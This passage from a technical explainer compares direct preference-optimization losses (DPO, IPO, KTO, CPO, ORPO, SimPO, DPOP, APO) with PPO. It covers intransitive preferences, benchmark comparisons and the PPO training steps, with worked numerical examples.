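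The amount of feedback on each pair also matters. If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the best policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore no longer constrains the policy on that pair.

Real preferences are rarely so one-sided, but small samples can make them look that way. If 80% of people would prefer one response to the other, three judges will all choose it in 51% of cases, and a single judge's choice will always look unanimous.

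Unlimited training on a fixed dataset would lead to a probability of zero. Developers usually stop much earlier, and a network that shares its parameters across many thousands of pairs rarely fits them all. Even so, β alone does not guarantee a policy close to the reference model.

### Preferences that no score can fit

Collecting more labels helps with small samples, but not if the true preferences break the Bradley–Terry assumption. Suppose annotators prefer translation A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, each 70% preference implies a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Score differences add up, so A must score 1.69 more than C and beat it 84% of the time. But annotators may prefer A to C only 60% of the time, which implies a difference of 0.41, and no three scores can produce all three differences.

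This can happen even when every annotator is careful and consistent. Suppose ten people each have a fixed ranking of three translations. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them A, C, B, three rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Seven of the ten prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer A to C. The mismatch comes entirely from pooling their votes.

Pooling labelers' preferences can even leave no consistent order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three labelers with different rankings are enough for a majority to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through a case in which each of these preferences has probability two-thirds. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. DPO starts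 with equal implicit rewards, so the gradients from these pairs cancel out and the policy learns nothing from them.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit the comparisons, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the developers collected. For the three translations, the fitted preferences would be as follows.

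| | Annotators | Fit to A–B and B–C pairs only | Fit to all three pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| A over C | 60% | 84% | 70% |

Without A–C pairs in the dataset, the fit looks perfect but badly overstates the preference for A over C. With all three pairs, every prediction is off by about ten percentage points. Both fits still rank the translations in the right order, but the errors affect how far training moves the policy. At β = 0.1, matching a 70% preference requires a shift of 8.5 in the gap between two log-probabilities, while matching the fitted 60% requires about 4.2.

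Pukdee and colleagues also identify a kind of data that always fits. If one source supplies the preferred responses and another independently supplies the dispreferred ones, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with the score

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two sources give to the response. Geng and colleagues built pairs of this form from a larger and a smaller model, without a judge. A good fit doesn't mean that the score measures quality, because the ratio reflects every difference between the two models, including how often they use bullet points. This agrees with Curci and colleagues' explanation for the failures of two-model data.

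Replacing people with an LLM judge may not restore consistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition than Bradley–Terry. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C is at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. The 70/70/60 pattern violates this condition, so changing the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve would not make it fit.

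The language models tested there violated the condition on every dataset, by more than chance would explain. In one example from a set of moral dilemmas, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it also strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Choices between lives may be less consistent than judgments of translations, so the example is a reason to test an LLM judge's consistency on the task at hand.

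### Why a larger model does not remove the mismatch

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. Let f(A, B) be the log-odds that A beats B, which is log(P/(1 − P)) for a probability P. For any three responses, they compute

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A)

If each response has a single score, the three differences cancel and the sum is zero. For the 70/70/60 pattern, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.29. For the cycle with two-thirds majorities, it is 2.08. The triangle-curl is calculated by squaring this sum and averaging over randomly drawn triples of responses. Wills and colleagues prove that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

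They then bound the excess loss, meaning how much worse the best available scores do than a predictor that knows every true preference probability:

excess loss ≤ ⅛ × (approximation error) + 1/24 × (triangle-curl)

The approximation error, which measures how closely the network can reproduce the best possible scores, shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A larger network does not change the triangle-curl, which depends only on the preferences. Because an upper bound alone would not prove that the loss stays high, Wills and colleagues add a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl. This lower bound holds when the true and predicted probabilities all stay at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

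If the three translations are the only responses and both members of each pair are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the triangle-curl is 0.37. The bound on the excess loss is then 0.015, and the best-fitting scores have an excess loss of about 0.014, which is small for a pattern that clearly breaks the assumption. Nobody can yet say how typical this is, because the work is purely theoretical and leaves a method for estimating triangle-curl from real data to future research.

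Dong and colleagues make the stronger claim that a reward model with a richer internal representation can do worse, because it distinguishes more responses and so exposes more conflicting preferences. They tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, and often found the lowest excess loss when the representation had an intermediate level of detail. Their analysis extends to DPO.

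The exposed conflicts alone cannot explain this result. A richer representation that keeps all the earlier information can still assign the earlier scores, so its lowest achievable loss cannot be higher. Any increase must come from limits on the scores or from how they are fitted. The safer conclusion, which Wills and colleagues prove, is that extra capacity does not remove the conflict between preferences.

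Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy in DPO as the share of comparisons in which the policy favors the preferred response over the other more strongly than the reference model does. A low excess loss guarantees an accuracy close to the best possible, but they stress that even perfect accuracy does not establish that the model's outputs have improved.

For example, suppose training moves the policy's log-probabilities from −42 for the better translation and −40 for the worse one to −41 and −40.5. The margin is 0.15, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, even though the policy still gives the worse translation a higher probability. If the log-probabilities instead move to −44 and −51, the margin is 0.9 and the loss is 0.341, the same as in the successful case. But the better translation is now about one-seventh as probable as before training, which is an instance of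 likelihood displacement. The probability lost by both translations goes to other outputs, which the judges may never have seen.

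## Choosing among the direct losses

DPO gave a loss of 0.341 whether training made the better translation more or less probable, because the formula contains only the difference between two log-ratios. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternative losses to address this and other weaknesses. Most keep DPO's training procedure and change the formula.

Two abbreviations keep the formulas short:

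u_w = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) and u_l = log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The DPO loss is then −log σ(β(u_w − u_l)). For the pair from the TED talk, the policy's log-probabilities later in training were −38 and −45, and the reference model's were −42 and −40. So u_w is 4, u_l is −5 and the gap is 9. With β at 0.1, DPO still widens the gap, and it would do so at any gap, though more weakly as the gap grows. Some of the losses below also use length, so suppose the preferred translation has 20 tokens and the dispreferred one has 25.

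### A limit on the margin: IPO and SLiC-HF

If one response always wins, DPO has no reason to stop widening the gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who pointed out this problem, proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as the remedy. It uses a squared loss with a fixed target:

L_IPO = (u_w − u_l − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The example pair's gap is larger than that, so its loss is 16 and the next training step narrows the gap.

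The difference from DPO is clearest when many people judge the same pair. If a share q of them prefers the first response, the average DPO loss is lowest at a gap of log(q/(1 − q))/β, and the average IPO loss at (2q − 1)/(2β). For β = 0.1:

| Share preferring the first response | 60% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gap under DPO | 4.1 | 11.0 | 29.4 | infinite |
| Best gap under IPO | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

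This limit matters most for pairs that only one person has judged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels and for training over several epochs (passes through the data).

The meaning of β in the IPO loss varies between sources. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) writes the loss as (β(u_w − u_l) − 1)², which makes the target for u_w − u_l 10 instead of 5 when β is 0.1. *GAW-PO* (2026), which tests a new loss against older ones, reuses DPO's setting of 0.1, noting that the original IPO paper has no recipe for training language models.

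SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) appeared in the same month as DPO. It uses a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and stays there. Raheja and Pochhi give it in DPO's terms:

L_hinge = max(0, 1 − β(u_w − u_l))

The example pair has a margin of 0.9, so its hinge loss is 0.1. The gradient with respect to the margin is constant until the margin reaches 1, then zero, whereas IPO pulls the margin back if it overshoots its target. The original SLiC-HF loss uses the policy's own log-probabilities, max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)), and adds an SFT term. With δ = 1, its hinge term would already be zero for this pair, because the preferred response's log-probability of −38 is 7 higher than the rejected response's −45.

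### Single labels: KTO

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), from 2024, needs no pairs. It learns from single labels, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With u for the log-ratio of a single response and z for the reference point, the loss is

- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(u − z))] for a response labelled good
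- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z − u))] for a response labelled bad

Here z is an estimate, from the current batch of examples, of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. If z is 2 and both weights are 1, the loss is 0.45 for the translation labelled good and 0.33 for the one labelled bad.

KTO also gives badly ranked examples much less weight than DPO does. Its weight on an example is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when u equals z and falls as u moves away from z in either direction. If a response is on the wrong side of z by 3 (after multiplying by β), the value is only 0.045, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −3 a weight of 0.95. KTO therefore limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also learns little from hard examples that are labelled correctly.

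KTO has three settings to tune, while IPO has one (*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, 2026). The training software also treats z as a constant when it computes the gradient, so it does not strictly minimize the stated loss. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that such shortcuts could in principle interfere with convergence.

Developers who have pairs can still use KTO by splitting each pair into a good and a bad example. *GAW-PO* does this with both weights set to 1. Splitting loses the information that the two responses answer the same prompt.

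### No reference model: CPO and ORPO

Xu and colleagues object to the cost of DPO's reference model, which doubles the memory for model weights and the processing time. Their Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) replaces it with a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability and so cancels out:

L_CPO = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x)) − log π(y_w | x)

The last part of the CPO loss is an SFT term on the preferred response. To justify dropping the reference model, Xu and colleagues prove that if the reference model exactly matched the distribution of preferred responses, the DPO loss would never exceed the first part of the CPO loss, up to a constant. Minimizing that first part would therefore minimize an upper bound on this DPO loss. Ordinary DPO uses the SFT checkpoint as its reference model, so the theorem does not imply that CPO approximates ordinary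 DPO.

A short calculation shows where such a bound comes from. Let d be β times the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses, and k the same quantity for the reference model. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(k − d)), and CPO's first part is log(1 + e^(−d)). When k is positive, as it should be for an ideal policy,

log(1 + e^(k − d)) ≤ log(1 + e^(−d)) + k

and k stays constant during training. When k is negative, the inequality holds even without the added k. Any frozen reference model therefore has a bound of this kind, so the bound alone is weak support for the method. Two losses can satisfy it and still lead to different policies.

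With the ideal policy as the reference, even a policy that matched it would have a DPO loss of 0.693, and training would keep raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Xu and colleagues therefore require the policy to stay close to the distribution of preferred responses, and this constraint becomes the SFT term in the loss.

DPO starts from a margin of zero, whereas CPO starts from the policy's actual ranking, which for the TED pair is −42 against −40, a margin of −0.2. After the small shift to −41 and −40.5 from the previous section, the pair is ranked correctly under DPO but still wrongly under CPO.

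CPO's removal of the reference model saves less memory than it first appears, because developers using other methods can compute that model's log-probabilities in advance and store them. If they train with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, they can also recover the reference model by switching those matrices off. A stronger reason to choose CPO is its effect on translation, where Xu and colleagues report automatic scores on a par with GPT-4's.

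Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), also from 2024, aims to save a whole training stage. It starts from a model without prior SFT and trains on both goals at once. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the loss as

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w | x) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)), with odds(y) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x))

Here p is the probability per token, the geometric mean over the response. Without the averaging, 1 − p would be nearly 1 for any long text, and the odds would nearly equal the probability. In the example, the preferred translation has an average log-probability of −38/20 = −1.9, so p is 0.150 and the odds are 0.176. The dispreferred translation has an average of −1.8, so p is 0.165 and the odds are 0.198. ORPO therefore treats the pair as wrongly ranked, although the preferred translation as a whole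 is about 1,100 times as probable.

### Log-probability per token: SimPO

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) makes the same comparison per token, using log-probabilities directly, and requires a minimum lead γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens. Dividing by length is meant to stop the policy from gaining margin simply by writing longer responses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* describes SimPO as DPO with a constant reference, a margin offset and length normalization.

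*GAW-PO* uses the settings from SimPO's official implementation, β = 10 and γ/β = 0.3. These set a target margin of 0.3 between the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. In the example pair, the preferred response's average is 0.1 lower, so the expression inside σ is −4, the loss is 4.02 and the gradient weight is 98% of its maximum. Whether this is desirable depends on the text. A correct translation that needs rare technical terms will have a low average even when it is clearly the more probable of the two.

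SimPO's two settings interact, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that they are hard to choose. It replaces them with a single threshold, computed before training from the distribution of reward gaps. The learning rate may also need adjusting. The model in *GAW-PO* did not learn at SimPO's rate, so the researchers doubled it.

### Control over the direction: DPO-Positive and APO

Removing the reference model does not by itself keep the preferred response probable. DPO-Positive, also written DPOP, keeps the reference model and subtracts a penalty when the preferred response has become less probable than it was at the start:

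L_DPOP = −log σ(β[u_w − u_l − λ · max(0, −u_w)])

For the example pair, u_w is 4, so the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. In the unsuccessful case at the end of the previous section, the log-probabilities had fallen to −44 and −51, so u_w was −2 and u_l was −11. With λ = 5, the penalty is 10 and the loss rises from 0.341 to 0.744. While the penalty applies, raising log π(y_w | x) lowers the loss six times as fast as reducing log π(y_l | x) by the same amount.

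Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) lets developers choose the direction according to the quality of their data. It has two versions:

- APO-Zero: L = −σ(βu_w) + σ(βu_l)
- APO-Down: L = σ(βu_w) − σ(β(u_w − u_l))

APO-Zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. It suits data in which the preferred responses are better than the model's own. APO-Down lowers both probabilities and widens the gap between them. It is meant for data in which even the preferred responses are worse than the model's own. At β = 0.1, APO-Down's loss is −0.11 for the successful case and −0.26 for the unsuccessful one, so it favours the outcome that DPO-Positive penalizes. This makes sense for weak data like that used by Geng and colleagues.

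### Comparisons with equal tuning

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different models, data and amounts of tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight losses with the same procedure. They compared DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and APO-Zero, along with NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, which also set separate goals for the two responses. They trained every model with SFT first. They removed ORPO's built-in SFT term and added a β so that it could run the same way as the others.

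For general chat, they trained 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For each loss, they generally tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates and reported the best result. LLM judges compared the answers with a fixed model's on ArenaHard and on AlpacaEval 2, where the win rate was corrected for length. For mathematics, they trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on about 53,000 pairs and checked the final answers on six benchmarks. The table shows win rates for chat and average accuracy for mathematics, all in percent.

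| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
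| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Every loss improves greatly on SFT alone. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO score similarly, and none is best in every case. The AlpacaEval figures for the 8-billion-parameter model have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the order of those four on that benchmark means little. On the simpler task of summarizing Reddit posts, all eight losses had win rates between 87% and 93%.

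The clearest division is between losses that use only the difference between the two responses' scores and losses that set a target for each response. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the two groups differ by 5.1 points on average. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, none gives a larger gap. The Mistral model showed the same pattern, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did not show it clearly.

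Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in differences between prompts, since some have higher scores than others for both responses. This doesn't affect a loss based on the difference between the two scores. A loss with separate goals for the two responses also trains the model to correct the overall level, which uses some of its capacity. In a simulation with tiny networks, the two groups of losses differed most at a medium network size. Very small networks could not do either job well, and larger ones could do both. The simulation fits the results, but its networks are very different from a real language model.

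On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, IPO did best with β = 0.001, which sets the target gap at 500. Few pairs are likely to overshoot that target, so IPO's penalty for overshooting probably had little to do with its good result. The best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 depending on model and task, so a comparison that fixes it at 0.1 can make DPO look worse than it is.

ORPO's main selling point is its single training stage, but in a separate test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, single-stage ORPO had a win rate of only 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training with only ORPO's preference term gave 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Keeping the SFT term in that second stage lowered the result to 13.4%. These results count against adding an SFT term by default, though it may be more useful in translation, where preferred outputs are often good enough to imitate.

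The tuning was not perfectly equal. The researchers tried only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and they skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models. They did not test KTO, CPO, SLiC-HF or DPO-Positive.

### Twenty losses at default settings

Li (2026) also covers those four losses in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, but without tuning each one. Li trained Qwen models on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li ran each of 20 losses five times.

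| Loss | Correct answers, mean of five runs |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% |
| IPO | 52.4% |
| CPO | 51.4% |
| KTO | 50.5% |
| Hinge loss | 49.9% |
| DPO | 49.8% |
| APO | 48.1% |
| SimPO | 38.2% |

None of the 19 alternatives was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of tests, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss matters by only about one percentage point and recommends plain DPO. The data don't support such a small figure. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant, so five runs could not reliably detect differences of that size. In 12 of the 20 cases, all five runs also ended with the same training loss because a software fault kept the data in the same order.

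SFT alone scored 54.4% in a separate set of runs, better than DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at this model size. That may explain why ORPO and DPO-Positive did best, since both give extra weight to raising the probability of the preferred response.

SimPO probably did poorly because of its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so γ/β was 5 instead of the official 0.3. This ratio is the target for how far the preferred response's average log-probability per token should exceed the dispreferred response's. To reach a target of 5, the average token of the preferred response would have to be about 150 times as probable as that of the dispreferred one, which would hardly ever happen. For the example pair, the dispreferred translation's log-probability would have to fall from −1.8 per token to −6.9.

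But with the same settings at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%) and KTO (80.2%). Li attributes much of this reversal to formatting, because SimPO's answers more often had the exact form the grading software expected. The differences also shrank on other tests. Five methods that differed by 19 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters were within 0.5 points of each other on MATH, a harder benchmark. The study has a single author, uses one model family and has not been peer reviewed, so its rankings are weaker evidence than those of Gorbatovski and colleagues.

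### Is SimPO the best default?

Raheja and Pochhi's January 2026 survey recommends SimPO for most developers and says it consistently outperforms DPO. Its results table lists AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 31.5% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but does not make clear which experiments the figures come from.

When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses, SimPO's lead on that benchmark was 0.8 points instead of 6.4. Its lead was somewhat larger on ArenaHard, but DPO was ahead on mathematics at both model sizes. Geng and colleagues compared the two on the weak preference data described earlier, trying several learning rates and settings for SimPO. DPO averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks and SimPO averaged 62.4. SimPO was better at code but scored 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for DPO. These results make SimPO a reasonable alternative to test, but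 not a better default than DPO.

The survey also rates SimPO highly for stability, which is hard to reconcile with the training failure in *GAW-PO* and with Li's results at small scale. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses with a reference model were generally less likely to deteriorate as the settings changed than losses without one, although the best quality each could reach was similar.

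The survey's theory shows that DPO, IPO and the hinge loss apply different functions to the same quantity, β(u_w − u_l). Raheja and Pochhi claim that KTO, SimPO and ORPO are special cases too, but these don't fit the formula, because KTO doesn't use pairs and the other two don't use a reference model.

Their account of likelihood displacement has a similar problem. They state that the DPO loss reacts more strongly to the log-probability of the dispreferred response than to that of the preferred one, but the loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it reacts equally strongly to both. The claim can hold for the probabilities themselves, because the same small change has a larger effect on the loss when the response is less probable. They suggest IPO as a remedy, but its loss is 16 in both the successful and the unsuccessful case, so it can at most limit the problem by stopping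 the gap from growing.

### Matching the loss to the situation

DPO with a properly tuned β is a sensible starting point for paired data. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, it worked better than SimPO and ORPO when the model had been trained on only 1% to 5% of the usual SFT data. The other losses suit more specific circumstances. The rows for DPO-Positive and APO are based mainly on how the formulas work, because there is little controlled evidence for either loss.

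| Data at hand | Memory | Main worry | Suitable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with reasonably reliable labels | Room for a reference model, or for its stored log-probabilities | Getting a dependable baseline | DPO |
| Pairs with one or few judgments each | Same as for DPO | Treating a chance result as certain | IPO, with a target gap chosen for the data |
| Single good or bad labels | Room for a reference model | No pairs to compare | KTO |
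| Pairs whose preferred responses are worth imitating | One model only | Losing fluency or accuracy without a reference model | CPO |
| Pairs, and a model that has already had SFT | One model only | Cost | ORPO's preference term, with a tuned β |
| Pairs that differ a lot in length | One model only | Growing length | SimPO, with β, γ and learning rate tuned together |
| Pairs that differ in only a few words | Same as for DPO | Preferred responses becoming less probable | DPO-Positive |
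| Preferred responses clearly better than the model's own | Same as for DPO | Moving away from good responses | APO-Zero, with DPO as a comparison |
| Preferred responses worse than the model's own | Same as for DPO | Imitating weak responses | APO-Down, with DPO as a comparison |

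## Direct training or a reward model, fixed data or fresh samples

The losses compared so far all use pairs that developers collect before training. RLHF with PPO also trains a separate reward model and keeps sampling new responses from the policy. The methods in DPO and PPO comparisons usually differ in both respects, but developers can make each choice separately.

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses from the policy |
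|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | DPO and the other direct losses | DPO on new pairs that people or an LLM judge compare |
| Separate reward model | Fine-tuning on those responses in a dataset that the reward model scores highest | PPO, or DPO on new pairs that the reward model labels |

On-policy data is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data comes from any other source. The difference is a matter of degree, because if a developer samples a large batch and trains on it for many steps, the last steps use text from an outdated version of the model.

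PPO's reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO would use, as Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, so it adds no human judgments. PPO uses it to score new responses that nobody has judged. Fresh samples therefore help only if those scores are reasonably accurate.

### PPO step by step

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, describe a complete setup for a model with 13 billion parameters. It needs four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the frozen reward model and a value model. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to predict, from an unfinished response, how much reward is still to come. Training repeats these steps:

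1. Generate. The policy writes one response to each of 64 prompts.
2. Score. The reward model gives each complete response a single number.
3. Assign rewards to tokens. Each token receives −β log(π/π_ref), its share of the KL penalty. The last token also receives the reward model's score.
4. Compute advantages. For each token, the software adds up the rewards from that token to the end of the response. It then subtracts what the value model predicted just before the token. A positive advantage means that the response turned out better than expected.
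5. Update the policy. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.
6. Update the value model, so that its predictions come closer to the totals from step 4.

In this invented example, a response has three tokens, β is 0.05 and the reward model's score is 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
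| Reward for the token | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 + 2 = 1.95 |
| Total from here to the end | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Value model's prediction | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Advantage | 0.74 | 0.46 | −0.15 |

The update makes the first two tokens more probable and the third less probable, although all three belong to the same high-scoring response. DPO has no such per-token estimate, because a preference pair only records which whole response was preferred.

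PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With A for the advantage and ρ for the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it, the loss for a token is

L = −min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20% more probable than before. This matters only when the software takes several steps on the same responses. In their main runs, Ivison and colleagues took one step per batch, so ρ stayed at 1. (Their printed formula has the reference model in the denominator of ρ. The standard denominator is the policy that generated the text, as in Tajwar and colleagues' description.)

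Generating text took more than 95% of the 60-hour training run. Sampling for 512 prompts at a time cut the run to 12 hours, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1 because many updates then used slightly outdated responses.

PPO is also sensitive to its settings. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind CPO) describes training a 34-billion-parameter code model on programming problems. Before PPO, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A poor PPO result in a comparison may therefore come from the implementation.

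### Iterative and online DPO

DPO can use fresh samples too. In the iterative version that Xu, Fu and colleagues tested, each round has four steps:

1. Sample several responses per prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model and form preference pairs.
3. Train on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. Make the trained policy the new reference model, and start again.

The last step weakens the hold of the original model. If every round reached the exact optimum for the same reward r, the derivation of DPO gives the policy after k rounds as

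π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the model before the first round. Four rounds with β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round with β = 0.025. A developer who wants the trained model to stay close to the original can use the original as the reference in every round or raise β.

Online DPO runs the first three steps for every training batch instead of once per round. The pairs are always recent, but the labels have to arrive within seconds, so in practice they come from a reward model or an LLM judge.

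| | Networks in use | When the policy generates text | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy, and a reference model or its stored log-probabilities | Never | One fixed set |
| Iterative DPO | The same, plus a judge or reward model between rounds | Between rounds | New ones each round |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model, and a judge or reward model | For every batch | New ones for every batch |
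| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model and value model | For every batch | One fixed set, used to train the reward model |

### The sentiment experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO and PPO optimize their shared objective when the true reward is known. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews and had it continue openings of two to eight tokens. The true reward was a sentiment classifier's score, which was higher for more positive text. The fine-tuned model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier ranked them, giving six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.

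The researchers did 22 training runs with different methods and settings. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Reward-model errors could not have affected that version, so its lower reward must have come from the optimization itself.

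The conditions suited DPO. The model that training started from generated all the pairs, and the labels had no noise. Film reviews are often positive, so the model probably already wrote many good continuations.

### Later comparisons

Xu, Fu and colleagues compared the methods on harder tasks. The first three rows below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The dialogue score comes from a reward model not used in training, and helpfulness is measured relative to a published model. The last row, for the 34-billion-parameter code model, gives the share of competitive programming problems solved with ten submissions selected from 1,000 attempts.

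| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dataset, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety dataset, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Programming, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The paper says that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases, but iterative DPO produced a slightly higher share of safe answers, though PPO's answers were more helpful. When GPT-4 compared dialogue answers from PPO and DPO, it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

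In the programming experiment, the DPO model learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, while the PPO model learned from programs it wrote itself and was rewarded when they passed all the tests. The result shows how badly DPO can fail on such off-policy pairs, but it does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more closely, using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same labelled data from five public datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs each. PPO scored higher on average with every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. Its largest gain was in coding, where it led by 2.9 points on average and was ahead with all five datasets, but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

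PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes from a single dataset, the Chatbot Arena votes, with which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. With the other four datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower than DPO. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of PPO's gain in reasoning.

The choice of data had a much larger effect than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 public preference datasets tested.

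A separate reward model can score answers to prompts for which nobody has collected comparisons, an advantage that these averages don't capture. Ivison and colleagues used PPO with grade-school mathematics prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and accuracy on that kind of problem rose from 46% to 62%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse on prompts from outside that dataset. Even the large one was not always reliable. When the team added mathematics and coding prompts while training a Llama 3 model, its average score dropped to 58.9, below the 61.3 it had before PPO.

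### Why the results differ

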